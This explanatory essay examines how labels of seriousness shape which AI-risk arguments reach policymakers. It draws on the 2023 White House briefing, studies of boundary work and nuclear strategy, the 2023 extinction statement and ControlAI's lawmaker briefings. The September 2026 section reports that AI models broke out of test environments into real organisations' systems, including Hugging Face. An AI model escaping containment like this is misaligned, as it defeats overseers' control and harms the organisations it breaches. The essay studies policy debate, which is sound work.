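# How Judgements of Seriousness Affect Which AI Risk Arguments Reach Policymakers

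## What it means to call an argument serious, and who does the calling

Legislators, ministers and their staff hear far more arguments about artificial intelligence than they can examine, so they rely on quick signals of whether a claim, and the person making it, deserve attention. A seriousness label is a word or gesture that marks an argument or a speaker as worth or not worth hearing, without addressing whether the argument is sound. Examples include "credible", "fringe", a laugh and an invitation to testify. The seriousness filter is the combined effect of these labels on which arguments reach policymakers.

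Governments need some way to filter arguments, but any filter can fail in two ways. Wrongful exclusion is refusing to hear an argument that deserved a hearing, and wrongful admission is acting on an unsupported argument because it seemed respectable. Both are judged by the evidence available at the time, so a later disaster does not by itself prove that officials were wrong to ignore the person who predicted it. The stakes are unusual for AI because some of the arguments concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects.

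### The White House briefing of 30 March 2023

A well-known example of the filter comes from the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023). *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means…* (Asher, 2023) identifies the reporter who asked about AI as Peter Doocy of Fox News. Doocy began with an open letter published that week, which called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, as *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) recounts. He asked whether the White House would regulate. Jean-Pierre gave an ordinary policy answer, citing the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and an ongoing federal process, and the transcript records no laughter.

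Doocy then quoted an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies dangers from advanced AI. The expert had said that without an indefinite pause in development, "literally everyone on Earth will die." Doocy asked whether Jean-Pierre agreed that this did not sound good. The room laughed, as did Jean-Pierre, who complimented Doocy's delivery. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Doocy asked. Jean-Pierre replied that a comprehensive process was in place. Doocy also asked whether President Biden worried that AI could become self-aware. Jean-Pierre's answer included "We are taking this very seriously", followed by a remark about Doocy's "very dramatic" manner, more laughter, and a change of subject.

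Nobody in the exchange gave a reason to think the expert wrong. But the laughter is poor evidence of what anyone in the room believed, since reporters may have been laughing at Doocy's joking understatement, and press secretaries seldom rule on technical forecasts from a podium. The laughter also didn't end discussion of the subject. Two months later, leading researchers and company executives signed a public statement on extinction risk from AI. It is more telling that, within a few minutes, a letter warning of "profound risks" received a policy answer while a blunt prediction of death received a comment on style.

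Jean-Pierre had used the word "serious" in another sense earlier that afternoon. A reporter asked whether House Speaker Kevin McCarthy was serious about negotiating over the debt limit, and Jean-Pierre answered that the administration was, because it had published a budget. In that sense, being serious means committing to specifics.

### The route to a policymaker

An argument about AI often starts with a researcher and passes through several other people before it reaches an official. A journal editor can reject it as unscientific. A reporter can leave it out or include it as a curiosity. A think-tank analyst, who depends on officials' trust, may cut the embarrassing part from a briefing paper or replace it with something milder. Legislative staff decide what goes into the memo and whom to invite to the hearing. At the hearing, a legislator can still treat the witness as entertainment. Some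 arguments skip stages, as when an open letter goes straight to the press or a company sends lobbyists directly to the minister.

An argument can fail to reach policymakers without anyone suppressing it, because mild reluctance at each stage adds up. If five people in a row each independently have a 70 percent chance of passing an argument on, it reaches the end about 17 percent of the time (0.7⁵). In practice people copy one another, so their decisions are not independent, and whoever labels the argument first has disproportionate influence.

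### What a label can report

Someone who calls an argument crazy may mean that the speaker is incompetent, that the claim is implausible, or that being seen to agree would hurt the listener's reputation. The first two bear on whether to believe the argument, though the speaker's competence does so less directly. Doocy's "It sounds crazy. But is it?" distinguishes the claim's plausibility from the reputational risk of agreeing with it.

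An official can learn more from a dismissal when people dismiss arguments for being unsound than when they dismiss them for being embarrassing to repeat. If the people who pass arguments to officials dismiss 90 percent of unsound arguments and 30 percent of sound ones, a dismissal multiplies the odds that an argument is unsound by three (0.9 divided by 0.3). An official who started at even odds should then see a 75 percent chance that the argument is unsound. If they instead dismiss whatever would embarrass them to repeat, and sound arguments embarrass them as often as unsound ones, the multiplier is one and the official learns nothing about soundness from a dismissal. The official also learns nothing more from a dismissal by someone who has only heard about an earlier one, so dismissals from ten experts may be worth no more than a dismissal from one.

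### Who draws the line

Researchers do much of this sorting by arguing over what counts as science. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) studied how scientists publicly distinguish science from other activities, rather than searching, as philosophers had, for a feature unique to science. Gieryn uses "boundary work" to mean attributing selected characteristics to science in order to mark some other activity as non-science. Scientists use it to gain authority and career opportunities, deny both to people they call pseudoscientists, and protect their research from political interference.

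Gieryn's main Victorian example is John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in London and wanted more public support for science. The clergy were one obstacle. British governments asked the church for national days of prayer against cattle plague in 1865 and cholera in 1866, and when the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid, clergymen credited the nation's prayers. Tyndall encouraged an experiment, never carried out, in which the country would pray for one hospital and someone would compare its death rates before and after. Engineers were the other obstacle, since many Britons believed that self-taught mechanics had built the steam engine and the telegraph without help from theory. Science can be described as empirical or theoretical, pure or applied, and Gieryn found that scientists choose the description that best sets them apart from whichever rival they face.

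The boundary may still be right, since a label that serves the person who applies it can also be accurate. Schools teach chemistry and leave out alchemy, as Gieryn notes, and few people would want that reversed.

The standard account of how the press decides which views deserve a hearing is Daniel Hallin's 1986 book *The Uncensored War*. PressThink's *Audience Atomization Overcome* (2009), an essay by the press critic Jay Rosen, describes its three spheres. In the sphere of consensus, journalists feel no need to present opposing views. In the sphere of legitimate controversy, which includes elections and legislative debates, they aim for balance. The sphere of deviance holds views that journalists and the political mainstream "reject as unworthy of being heard", and journalists either omit these views or present them as radical or impossible. In these terms, the open letter of March 2023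 was already within legitimate controversy, while the prediction that everyone would die was still deviant. Rosen adds that the boundaries between spheres shift, usually without announcement, and that a presidential candidate can make an issue legitimate just by talking about it.

In a reply to Rosen reprinted by the University of Southern California, Hallin wrote that a small number of elite news organisations set these boundaries in the 1960s and 1970s, taking their cues mainly from political elites in Washington. Talk radio, cable television and the internet have since loosened that control, and different audiences now have different spheres. One official's sources can therefore respect an argument about AI that another's find absurd. Hallin warned against overstating this change, because coverage of the Iraq war looked much like coverage of Vietnam. Journalists or their bosses feared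 how the public would treat them if they seemed to agree with critical views, and this fear was one of the strongest forces keeping those views out.

An argument can also fail because nobody raises it. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, complained that political scientists looked for power only where someone made a decision. They used the term nondecision-making for limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. In their example, from a study of a small town called Springdale, school administrators had real grievances but kept quiet, so no one had to overrule them. They knew that rural values prevailed, that the town settled every issue by unanimous vote, and that people without professional training held most of the leading posts. A legislative aide who leaves extinction out of a memo to avoid making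 the boss wince is in much the same position.

Bachrach and Baratz answered the objection that nobody can observe a non-event by saying that a researcher can observe both the grievance and the values opposed to it. Geoffrey Debnam argued in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) that the concept of a nondecision still fails to separate covert control from a general bias in the system. His criticism also applies to AI policy. If a committee never discusses existential risk, its members may fear ridicule, lobbyists may have dissuaded them, or the subject may never have come up. Attributing the silence to the seriousness filter requires evidence that somebody held back, such as an interview or an early draft of a memo.

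Once a speaker gets a meeting with an official, the official has to decide how far to believe them. Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, says a speaker suffers a credibility deficit when prejudice leads a hearer to give them less credibility than they would otherwise have received, and has a credibility excess when prejudice leads the hearer to give them more. Fricker thinks hearers have an obvious duty to match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is offering the truth. A speaker's accent will rarely make a hearer reject a plainly believable claim, but it can stop the hearer from accepting a borderline one, and arguments about new technology are often borderline.

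Fricker reserves the term testimonial injustice for credibility deficits that come from prejudice. If a philosopher mistakes a medical ethicist for a physician and so discounts their remark about ethics, the mistake is innocent and no injustice is done. Wrongful exclusion is a broader idea that includes innocent mistakes, because the public loses the argument either way. The two approaches also differ on excess credibility. Fricker holds that a single case of it does not normally wrong the speaker. In policy, the harm falls on other people, who live with decisions based on a respected person's weak argument. Fricker also points out that credibility, unlike wealth, is not generally scarce, and an official can believe ten witnesses at once. But seats at the witness table are limited, and an overrated speaker may take one that a better-informed speaker needed.

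### Three camps, and the people outside them

Three loose camps supply most of the arguments about AI risk. The existential-risk camp is mainly concerned that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and its members often call their field AI safety or alignment. The AI ethics camp is mainly concerned with harm from systems in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuse. The industry camp includes AI companies, their investors and their allies in policy debates, who disagree among themselves about risk.

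Each camp has dismissive terms for the others. "Doomer" is the common put-down for someone in the existential-risk camp, and "shill" for someone who seems to be speaking for a company's financial interests. Members of the AI ethics camp use "hype" for inflated claims about what AI can do, whether they come from salespeople or from people predicting catastrophe. Bristow and colleagues collected examples of critics on the ethics side calling existential-risk arguments fearmongering, pseudo-religious and "untethered from reality", and of people on the existential-risk side dismissing ethics work as "pet issues" or a contest for status. Calling an argument "pseudo-religious" is boundary work of the kind Tyndall practised, while "doomer" mainly influences listeners, who don't want to be doomers themselves.

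Dismissals may come more often from AI ethics than from AI safety. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, expected to find both sides accusing each other of distraction about equally, but concluded that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. The AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker, for example, described existential risk as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Häggström, a mathematician who admits to leaning towards the safety side, based his conclusion on reading the literature rather than on a count. Comparing dismissals also leaves out other kinds of harm. Bristow and colleagues report that some ethics researchers suffered professionally for raising concerns, often at the hands of companies that now invest in the existential-risk agenda.

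The name-calling reflects an underlying disagreement about probability. The existential-risk camp thinks that continued progress will eventually produce autonomous agents nobody can control. According to Bristow and colleagues (2024), the ethics camp thinks the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible, if it is possible at all. These estimates affect whether each camp believes the other is arguing in good faith. People who find the danger nearly impossible will wonder why clever people keep warning about it, and may attribute the warnings to money or ideology. Häggström, who judges the ethicists' counterarguments weak, similarly turns to psychological explanations for why they persist.

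Many people fit no camp. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, told an interviewer that machines surpassing humans were a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, and said in the same sentence that those problems needed urgent attention. Others worry chiefly about the concentration of power in a few companies, or disagree over whether anyone should release powerful models openly. Members of the ethics and existential-risk camps also support many of the same policy proposals, and both groups believe that technology companies do not usually take responsibility seriously. Bristow and colleagues argue that people with mixed views help opposing groups understand each other, but a committee that invites one witness from each camp is unlikely to hear from them.

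### Why compare AI with nuclear disarmament

Experts and campaigners have long warned governments of nuclear catastrophe, and officials have had to decide whom to take seriously. Campaigners for abolition have heard for decades that they are unrealistic, most recently over the 2017 ban treaty, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Historians can compare the arguments officials dismissed with what those officials knew at the time, which is harder to do for AI because the debate is so young.

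AI and nuclear technology differ a great deal. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Hatz lists the usual objections to the comparison: AI is a general-purpose technology, private companies build much of it, its development is fast and uncertain, and experts disagree about the risks. Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful, because researchers can learn from working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

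The disagreement about risks matters most for the study of seriousness. Until the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 demonstrated what atomic bombs did, scientists were arguing from theory. One study in Hatz's review found that the physicist Leó Szilárd had at best limited or ambiguous success in his attempts to keep fission research secret and to alert policymakers. Another found that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive, largely because of the bomb's spectacular impact. One of these was the Baruch Plan, under which nations would have surrendered dangerous nuclear activities to an international body.

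The gravest AI harms are still forecasts, so a person warning of extinction from AI is in a position more like Szilárd's in 1939, before atomic bombs existed, than a disarmament campaigner's in 1960. Officials who reject disarmament usually accept that nuclear weapons could destroy cities and doubt only the remedy, but those who reject the extinction argument may doubt that the danger exists. The contrast is partial, because whether the threat of nuclear retaliation will keep deterring attacks is also a forecast, and many harms that concern the AI ethics camp are already happening.

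The choice of comparison also favours one side, because anyone who compares AI to nuclear weapons is already asking to be taken seriously. Hatz observes that nuclear models dominate proposals about global catastrophe, while the European Union's AI Act borrows from product safety law, and that one use of the nuclear precedent is to make radical proposals respectable enough to discuss. Critics in the AI ethics camp call the analogy faulty.

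## How wording and messengers win a hearing

### A year among nuclear strategists

*Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) is a first-hand account of how vocabulary can determine who counts as an expert. In the summer of 1984, Carol Cohn was one of 48 college teachers, ten of them women, at a workshop on nuclear weapons and arms control. The lecturers were civilians who moved between universities, think tanks and government and supplied the theory behind American nuclear policy. Cohn stayed on for a year at the university's centre on defence technology and arms control, where she attended lectures, talked with analysts and interviewed graduate students at the beginning, middle and end of their training.

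She liked many of the analysts, but their wording shocked her. They called attacks on cities "countervalue attacks" and dead civilians "collateral damage". A "clean bomb" was one that released more of its energy as blast and less as radiation.

Once she knew the vocabulary, Cohn decided not to use it, to see whether a well-informed person could hold a knowledgeable conversation in ordinary English. However complex her questions were, the men answered as though she were ignorant or simple-minded. It did not seem to occur to them that she was avoiding the jargon on purpose. She disliked the condescension and soon gave up. When she began to speak of "escalation dominance" and "subholocaust engagements", the analysts talked with her at length and in detail.

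Her knowledge stayed much the same while her vocabulary changed, which makes her account better evidence than most anecdotes. It is still one person's recollection, with no count of conversations. A man asking the same plain questions might have been received differently, and the analysts may have warmed to her with time. They also had some reason to treat fluency as a quick guide to training, since most people who have studied nuclear strategy use its terms. But they misjudged someone who had the training and didn't use those terms.

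The vocabulary also limited what she could say. The analysts did not use the word "peace", and anyone who used it sounded like "a soft-headed activist". The nearest respectable term was "strategic stability", which refers to a balance in the numbers and types of weapons.

Cohn takes an example from a 1985 magazine article. Suppose that two countries have 1,000 single-warhead missiles each, and that it takes two warheads to destroy a missile in its silo. A country that fires all its missiles destroys 500 of its enemy's and has none left, while its enemy still has 500. The article concluded that "the aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed." That is correct if only missiles are counted, but the country under attack has just absorbed a thousand nuclear explosions, while the attacker's territory is so far untouched.

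Analysts count missiles to work out whether a leader in a crisis will be tempted to fire first. If each missile carries ten warheads, one missile can destroy five enemy missiles, so the temptation is strong. That is a good reason to get rid of ten-warhead missiles, but it leaves open whether nuclear weapons protect the people they are supposed to protect. Cohn reports that the analysts regarded that question as separate from their work, and so unprofessional to ask, though they did not call it unimportant.

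Learning the language also changed what she thought about. She became less afraid of nuclear war and could talk about nuclear weapons for days without thinking of the people they would burn. She would get excited about a new military argument for promising not to use nuclear weapons first, then realise a day or two later that she had forgotten the moral one. Two proposals that had seemed far apart turned out to share assumptions she had rejected before she arrived, such as a permanent conflict of interests between the United States and the Soviet Union.

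Nobody with influence would therefore listen to critics of nuclear policy who refused to learn the language, but critics who learned it might stop thinking what they had come to say. In this way, the seriousness filter can keep out an argument without anyone excluding the person who came to make it.

Cohn also doubted that the language had much effect on decisions. She suspected, without having access to those decisions, that officials built weapons for other reasons and used strategic theory to justify them afterwards. If so, critics who mastered the language would gain less influence than they hoped. She cited Steven Kull's interviews with strategists, which she read as showing that some of them knew, at least some of the time, that their models did not match reality. They kept using the models because "other people" believed in them, though they could not say which people. This suggests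 that a professional community can enforce a standard of seriousness that some members privately doubt.

### What technical language is good for

In *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited* (2025), Colleen Larkin, a researcher on technology and international security, finds that newcomers to nuclear strategy still need its vocabulary and that the vocabulary still narrows their thinking. Larkin first read Cohn's essay as an undergraduate and saw the language as a challenge. Mastering it later became necessary for Larkin's career. Larkin admits feeling frustrated when outsiders recoiled from the jargon and went quiet in meetings, and attributes that frustration to indoctrination.

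Larkin nevertheless says that the language is far from useless. Every field has insider terms, and the great majority of people in nuclear policy want to reduce nuclear dangers. Moral questions also come up, and Larkin once saw nuclear policy professionals come close to a fistfight over the civilians who might die in a "limited" exchange.

The best defence of technical language is its precision. "First use" means using a nuclear weapon before the enemy does, perhaps a single one against an invading army. A "first strike" is an attempt to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before they can launch. A legislator who confuses the two will misunderstand what a no-first-use pledge rules out. Ordinary English can express both ideas, but it needs a full sentence for each.

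This defence works for terms that a speaker can translate on request, but less well for "limited nuclear war". Anyone who spells that phrase out has to assume that leaders will know the size and target of each incoming weapon, that their communications will survive, and that they will stay calm while being bombed. Larkin asks what such a war would look like and what "stability" means. An official who asks for the plain version can find out whether a term is shorthand for something definite or hides a question nobody has settled.

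### Four former officials call for abolition

On 4 January 2007 *The Wall Street Journal* published "A World Free of Nuclear Weapons", by four veterans of American security policy. George Shultz had been Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, and Henry Kissinger had held the same post under Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford. William Perry had been Bill Clinton's secretary of defence, and Sam Nunn had chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. They argued that relying on nuclear weapons for deterrence was becoming more hazardous and less effective. They endorsed the goal of abolishing the weapons and listed steps towards it, including deep cuts in arsenals, longer warning times, ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests and an end to the production of bomb material.

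Disarmament campaigners had proposed nearly all of this for decades. The article got a different reception because nobody could plausibly call its authors naive about power. Kissinger had made his name in the 1950s with a book on how the United States might fight a limited nuclear war.

An endorsement from an unlikely supporter can be evidence that a proposal is sound. Lifelong campaigners might endorse abolishing nuclear weapons whether or not the case for it was good, so their support is weak evidence. Suppose a former secretary of state would endorse abolition 20 percent of the time if the case was good and 4 percent of the time if it was bad. That endorsement would multiply the odds that the case is good by five. But four co-authors who had persuaded each other provide weaker evidence than four independent endorsements. Their experience was also in managing nuclear weapons, which does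 not show that anyone could verify abolition.

The goal became official policy within about two years. In Prague in April 2009, President Barack Obama committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons. He added that this might not happen in his lifetime and that the country would keep an effective arsenal in the meantime. The United Nations Security Council endorsed the goal that September. In 2010, the United States and Russia signed New START, which limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads.

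The proposed steps made less progress. The Senate has never ratified the test ban, and governments have never agreed a treaty to stop making bomb material. While seeking Senate votes for New START, the Obama administration promised $85 billion over ten years for the complex that maintains and builds American warheads. In 2017 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that operating and modernising the country's nuclear forces would cost $1.2 trillion over thirty years. New START expired in February 2026.

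Even New START may owe little to the article. The previous arms reduction treaty was due to expire in December 2009, and a Democratic president would probably have negotiated a successor anyway. In January 2010 the same four authors published another article, which called for more money for the laboratories that maintain American warheads. They had made abolition respectable as a distant aim, and officials could adopt it while continuing to modernise the weapons.

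### The extinction statement of 2023

People worried about AI tried something similar on 30 May 2023 (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single 22-word sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bill Gates, the congressman Ted Lieu and a former United Nations disarmament chief also signed.

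The preamble, which DW observed is more than twice as long as the statement, says that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement should create "common knowledge" of how many experts share that concern. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it too. Ten researchers may each worry about extinction but stay silent because they think the other nine would laugh. If all ten sign a public list, each learns that the others are worried, and that the others know this too. In their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers also hoped to move the subject "further into the overton window", the range of ideas a politician can support without seeming extreme.

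A sentence this short gains signatures by leaving out any probability, date, mechanism or policy, so people who disagree about all of those can sign it. An official who reads it learns that well-informed people take the danger seriously, but not why. The open letter of March 2023, by contrast, called for a pause, so anyone who thought a pause unworkable had a reason to reject it, whatever they thought of the risk.

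Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the statement to the European Parliament in September 2023. In November, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England, including those of the United States and China, acknowledged that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It is hard to say how much of this was due to the statement. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who called the Bletchley meeting, had met three of the chief executives six days before the statement came out.

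### Briefing British lawmakers

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants strict limits on the most powerful AI systems, has used the statement to get a hearing from lawmakers. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, describes meetings with more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. A little over a third were MPs, a similar share were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. García Martínez led most of the briefings with a colleague, so this is an advocate's report of her own results.

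García Martínez compares two ways to raise extinction risk with lawmakers. If she says that AI poses an extinction risk, they ask how, and she has to make the whole case as a stranger from a campaign group, without the authority to convince them. If she instead says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and hands over the list, lawmakers read the names. Some remark, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." She says they then understand that what follows matters to others besides her.

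Her advice comes from experience, and she doesn't count how often each opening worked. The remark about Gates still illustrates how a list of signatories serves partly as evidence of expert opinion and partly as a list of celebrities. Gates is famous, but Hinton and Bengio know far more about how these systems learn, and a lawmaker scanning the page may not distinguish fame from expertise.

Some lawmakers objected that technology executives exaggerate AI's power to attract investment. García Martínez responded by citing people whose motives looked better. She said that Hinton had left Google to speak freely, and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak publicly about the risks.

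García Martínez's advice on wording is the opposite of what Cohn learned. She tells advocates to avoid terms such as "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking", explain how AI systems work before saying what might go wrong, and offer phrases a politician can repeat to constituents, such as "AI is grown, not built." Their lessons differ because Cohn was talking to specialists, who used vocabulary to recognise colleagues. A member of Parliament with three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, doesn't have that vocabulary and judges visitors by other signs, such as names, polls and press coverage. When García Martínez showed lawmakers newspaper articles, they often asked to keep them.

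Parliamentarians are usually too polite to tell a visitor that an idea is stupid, so García Martínez measures success by what they do afterwards. When asked, one in three publicly supported the campaign, acknowledging the concern that AI poses an extinction risk and calling for targeted regulation of the most advanced systems. People had told her team at the outset that lawmakers would never sign anything so strongly worded.

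This is better evidence than applause, and it counts against the idea that politicians stop listening when they hear the word "extinction". But the lawmakers had agreed to a meeting, so they were probably more open than their colleagues, and they made up only about 4 percent of the legislatures involved. Supporting a campaign is also easy for a backbencher, and much easier than voting for a law that a large industry opposes.

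### Coxon, Hubinger and September 2026

In the second week of September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a post on X. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote, accusing both of "gambling with our lives." The post drew 159 million views, according to Newton (2026) in *The AI safety vibe shift*.

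Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," Hubinger wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which means ensuring that AI far more capable than people does what its developers intend. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that the figure is a personal estimate. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, points out that it is close to the 10 percent chance of losing control of advanced AI that the typical respondent gave in a 2022 survey of researchers.

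Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before and attracted far less attention. One difference, according to Nolan, is that this time current employees backed the person who left. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team and was posting in a personal capacity, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Critics can dismiss someone who quits as disgruntled, and a chief executive's warnings as advertising. It is harder to dismiss a senior scientist in either way for saying on the record that their employer has no plan, though some commentators did, including Serazio (2026) in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*.

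Hubinger had been saying much the same for years. Newton quotes a 2022 talk in which Hubinger guessed that an AI that thought it could kill us "just murders us." The speaker and the message were nearly the same in 2022 and 2026, so something else must explain the different reception. One possible explanation is Anthropic's status. In 2022 the company had not yet released its Claude models, and by September 2026 it was worth $965 billion.

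The evidence had also changed. During the summer of 2026, AI models from more than one company had broken out of their test environments and into the systems of real organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks such events explain most of the reaction to Coxon's post. He argues that people had been warning about AI for years with little effect, and that the incidents and a run of AI breakthroughs in mathematics made others readier to listen. On that view, Coxon's post was unremarkable but came at a lucky time. Casey Newton, a columnist who follows the industry closely and has disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, was barely struck by the post at first.

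If Lambert is right, part of the change was reasonable. People who had doubted that AI systems would act against their developers' wishes had seen some do it, and that should have made them listen more closely, whoever was speaking. The break-ins do not show that extinction is likely, but they count against the view that loss of control is pure fantasy. Nobody can tell from view counts how much of the new interest came from that evidence and how much from Anthropic's prestige or from fear.

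View counts are also poor evidence about policymakers. In *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report a surge in public attention, which company chiefs increased by calling for a slowdown. They write for the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement and welcomes such attention. Newton reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence earlier that month, and that Senator Josh Hawley was opening an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. All three had reasons to act that did not depend on Coxon. The White House and several AI companies changed their positions later that autumn.

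### Whether to say it plainly

People in the existential-risk camp disagree about how frankly to talk to officials. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares (2025) argues that many of them bring dismissal on themselves. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Peter Doocy had quoted one of its experts at the White House. Soares says listeners are good at reading social cues, so a speaker who seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone teaches them to treat the belief as shameful. He argues that speakers are more likely to get a serious response if they treat the danger as obvious and serious.

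Soares describes a dinner with an elected official where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest remark from the guests was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence might start wiping out humanity in as little as three years. In this story, the guests had censored themselves in front of an official who was more alarmed than they sounded.

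The sharpest disagreement concerns SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to say openly that AI threatens extinction and to propose rules strong enough to address that threat. A friend who helped write the bill concluded from the veto that this advice was wrong, since a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares concluded the opposite. Politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance were attacking AI regulation as a gift to China or to established companies, which suggested to him that they had not understood the bill as being about extinction. He argues that listeners find it suspicious when people who say they expect everyone to die ask for annual reports.

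A mild proposal can make a frightening claim sound insincere, but Soares understates how strong the bill was. It also required developers to be able to shut their models down. Legislators often pass weak versions of laws because they can't get stronger ones passed, and Soares concedes that the episode fits both his view and his friend's.

As further evidence, Soares cites the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of the seven national security professionals they asked for endorsements, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The sample is small, and Soares published these figures himself while promoting the book. Most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none had endorsed it publicly when Soares wrote. That result is awkward for a theory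 about how to persuade politicians, though it suggests that the risk of being seen to agree held these politicians back more than disbelief did.

In the comments on the post, one commenter agreed that speakers should not sound ashamed but warned against treating contested beliefs as obvious. The commenter argued that listeners who don't find the claim obvious may wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are idiots, and may feel unable to ask "why do you think that?" The commenter advised speakers to state the concern plainly and signal which parts are likely to be new or hard to accept. Soares replied that he was not asking anyone to fake certainty. He uses "courage" to mean naming what one believes to be the main problem, which a speaker can do politely.

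Others advise starting from harms people already recognise. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. They argue that campaigners should build public pressure around everyday concerns and use it to win rules that also reduce the larger dangers. In 2026 the Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial on 3,467 British adults and got a similar ranking. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm from AI scored 100 and human extinction scored 14.

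Both results concern mobilisation, which means getting the public to act, for example by signing a petition. That is a poor measure of whether an argument persuades officials. People deciding whether to protest consider how close the harm is and whether protesting will help, and extinction seems remote and hard to prevent by protesting, even to someone who finds it plausible. Officials can act on remote dangers as part of their job. Few people march for stricter bank capital rules or larger vaccine stockpiles, but governments adopt them because specialists persuade ministers.

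Participants in a message test read a short text alone, while García Martínez had 45 minutes, a list of signatories and the chance to answer questions. The theme that ranked last with the public still won support from a third of the lawmakers she briefed. These figures are not directly comparable, and public opinion does reach politicians, which is why ControlAI brings polls to its meetings. But the message tests do not show that an advocate should avoid the word "extinction" when meeting a minister.

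A speaker can also start from a familiar harm and still be candid, if they go on to the unfamiliar one. García Martínez lays groundwork before she discusses loss of control, and she still asks lawmakers to put their names to a sentence about extinction. The guests at Soares's dinner stopped at the familiar harm. An official who hears only about the familiar harm will weigh, and perhaps reject, an argument the speaker does not think is the important one.

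### Whether policymakers have simply not heard the argument

Perhaps most policymakers have never heard the extinction argument, and so have not judged it by its wording or its messengers. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their staff knew slightly more but seldom had time to follow the subject. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Several offices said that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

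If the main obstacle were that lawmakers hadn't heard the argument, explaining it should change what they do, and in a third of cases it apparently did. Unsolicited emails also worked better than García Martínez expected. Lawmakers who thought the subject ridiculous could easily have ignored her.

But two-thirds of the lawmakers she briefed did not publicly support the campaign, and ignorance of the argument can't explain why. Some presumably thought the argument weak, and some may have agreed with it but disliked the proposed regulation or feared looking foolish. One gave her team a poor reason for not worrying, which was that if a company were developing an unacceptably dangerous system, the board would stop it.

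Her results also cannot show the effect of the argument alone, because she delivered it together with Hinton, Bengio and Gates. ControlAI could measure the messengers' effect by randomly assigning lawmakers to a briefing with or without the signatories, then comparing the two groups' answers. If it asked each lawmaker afterwards what they believed in private and what they would say in public, the gap between those answers would measure embarrassment.

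The seriousness filter can itself cause a lack of exposure. An advocate who believes that no lawmaker will sign a statement about extinction has little reason to ask one, so the lawmaker never hears the argument. García Martínez's team was advised not to ask but asked anyway. The dinner guests who talked about Iran filtered in the same way in person. Both cases answer Debnam's objection to nondecisions because someone either advised holding back or held back, though both reports come from advocates with a point to make.

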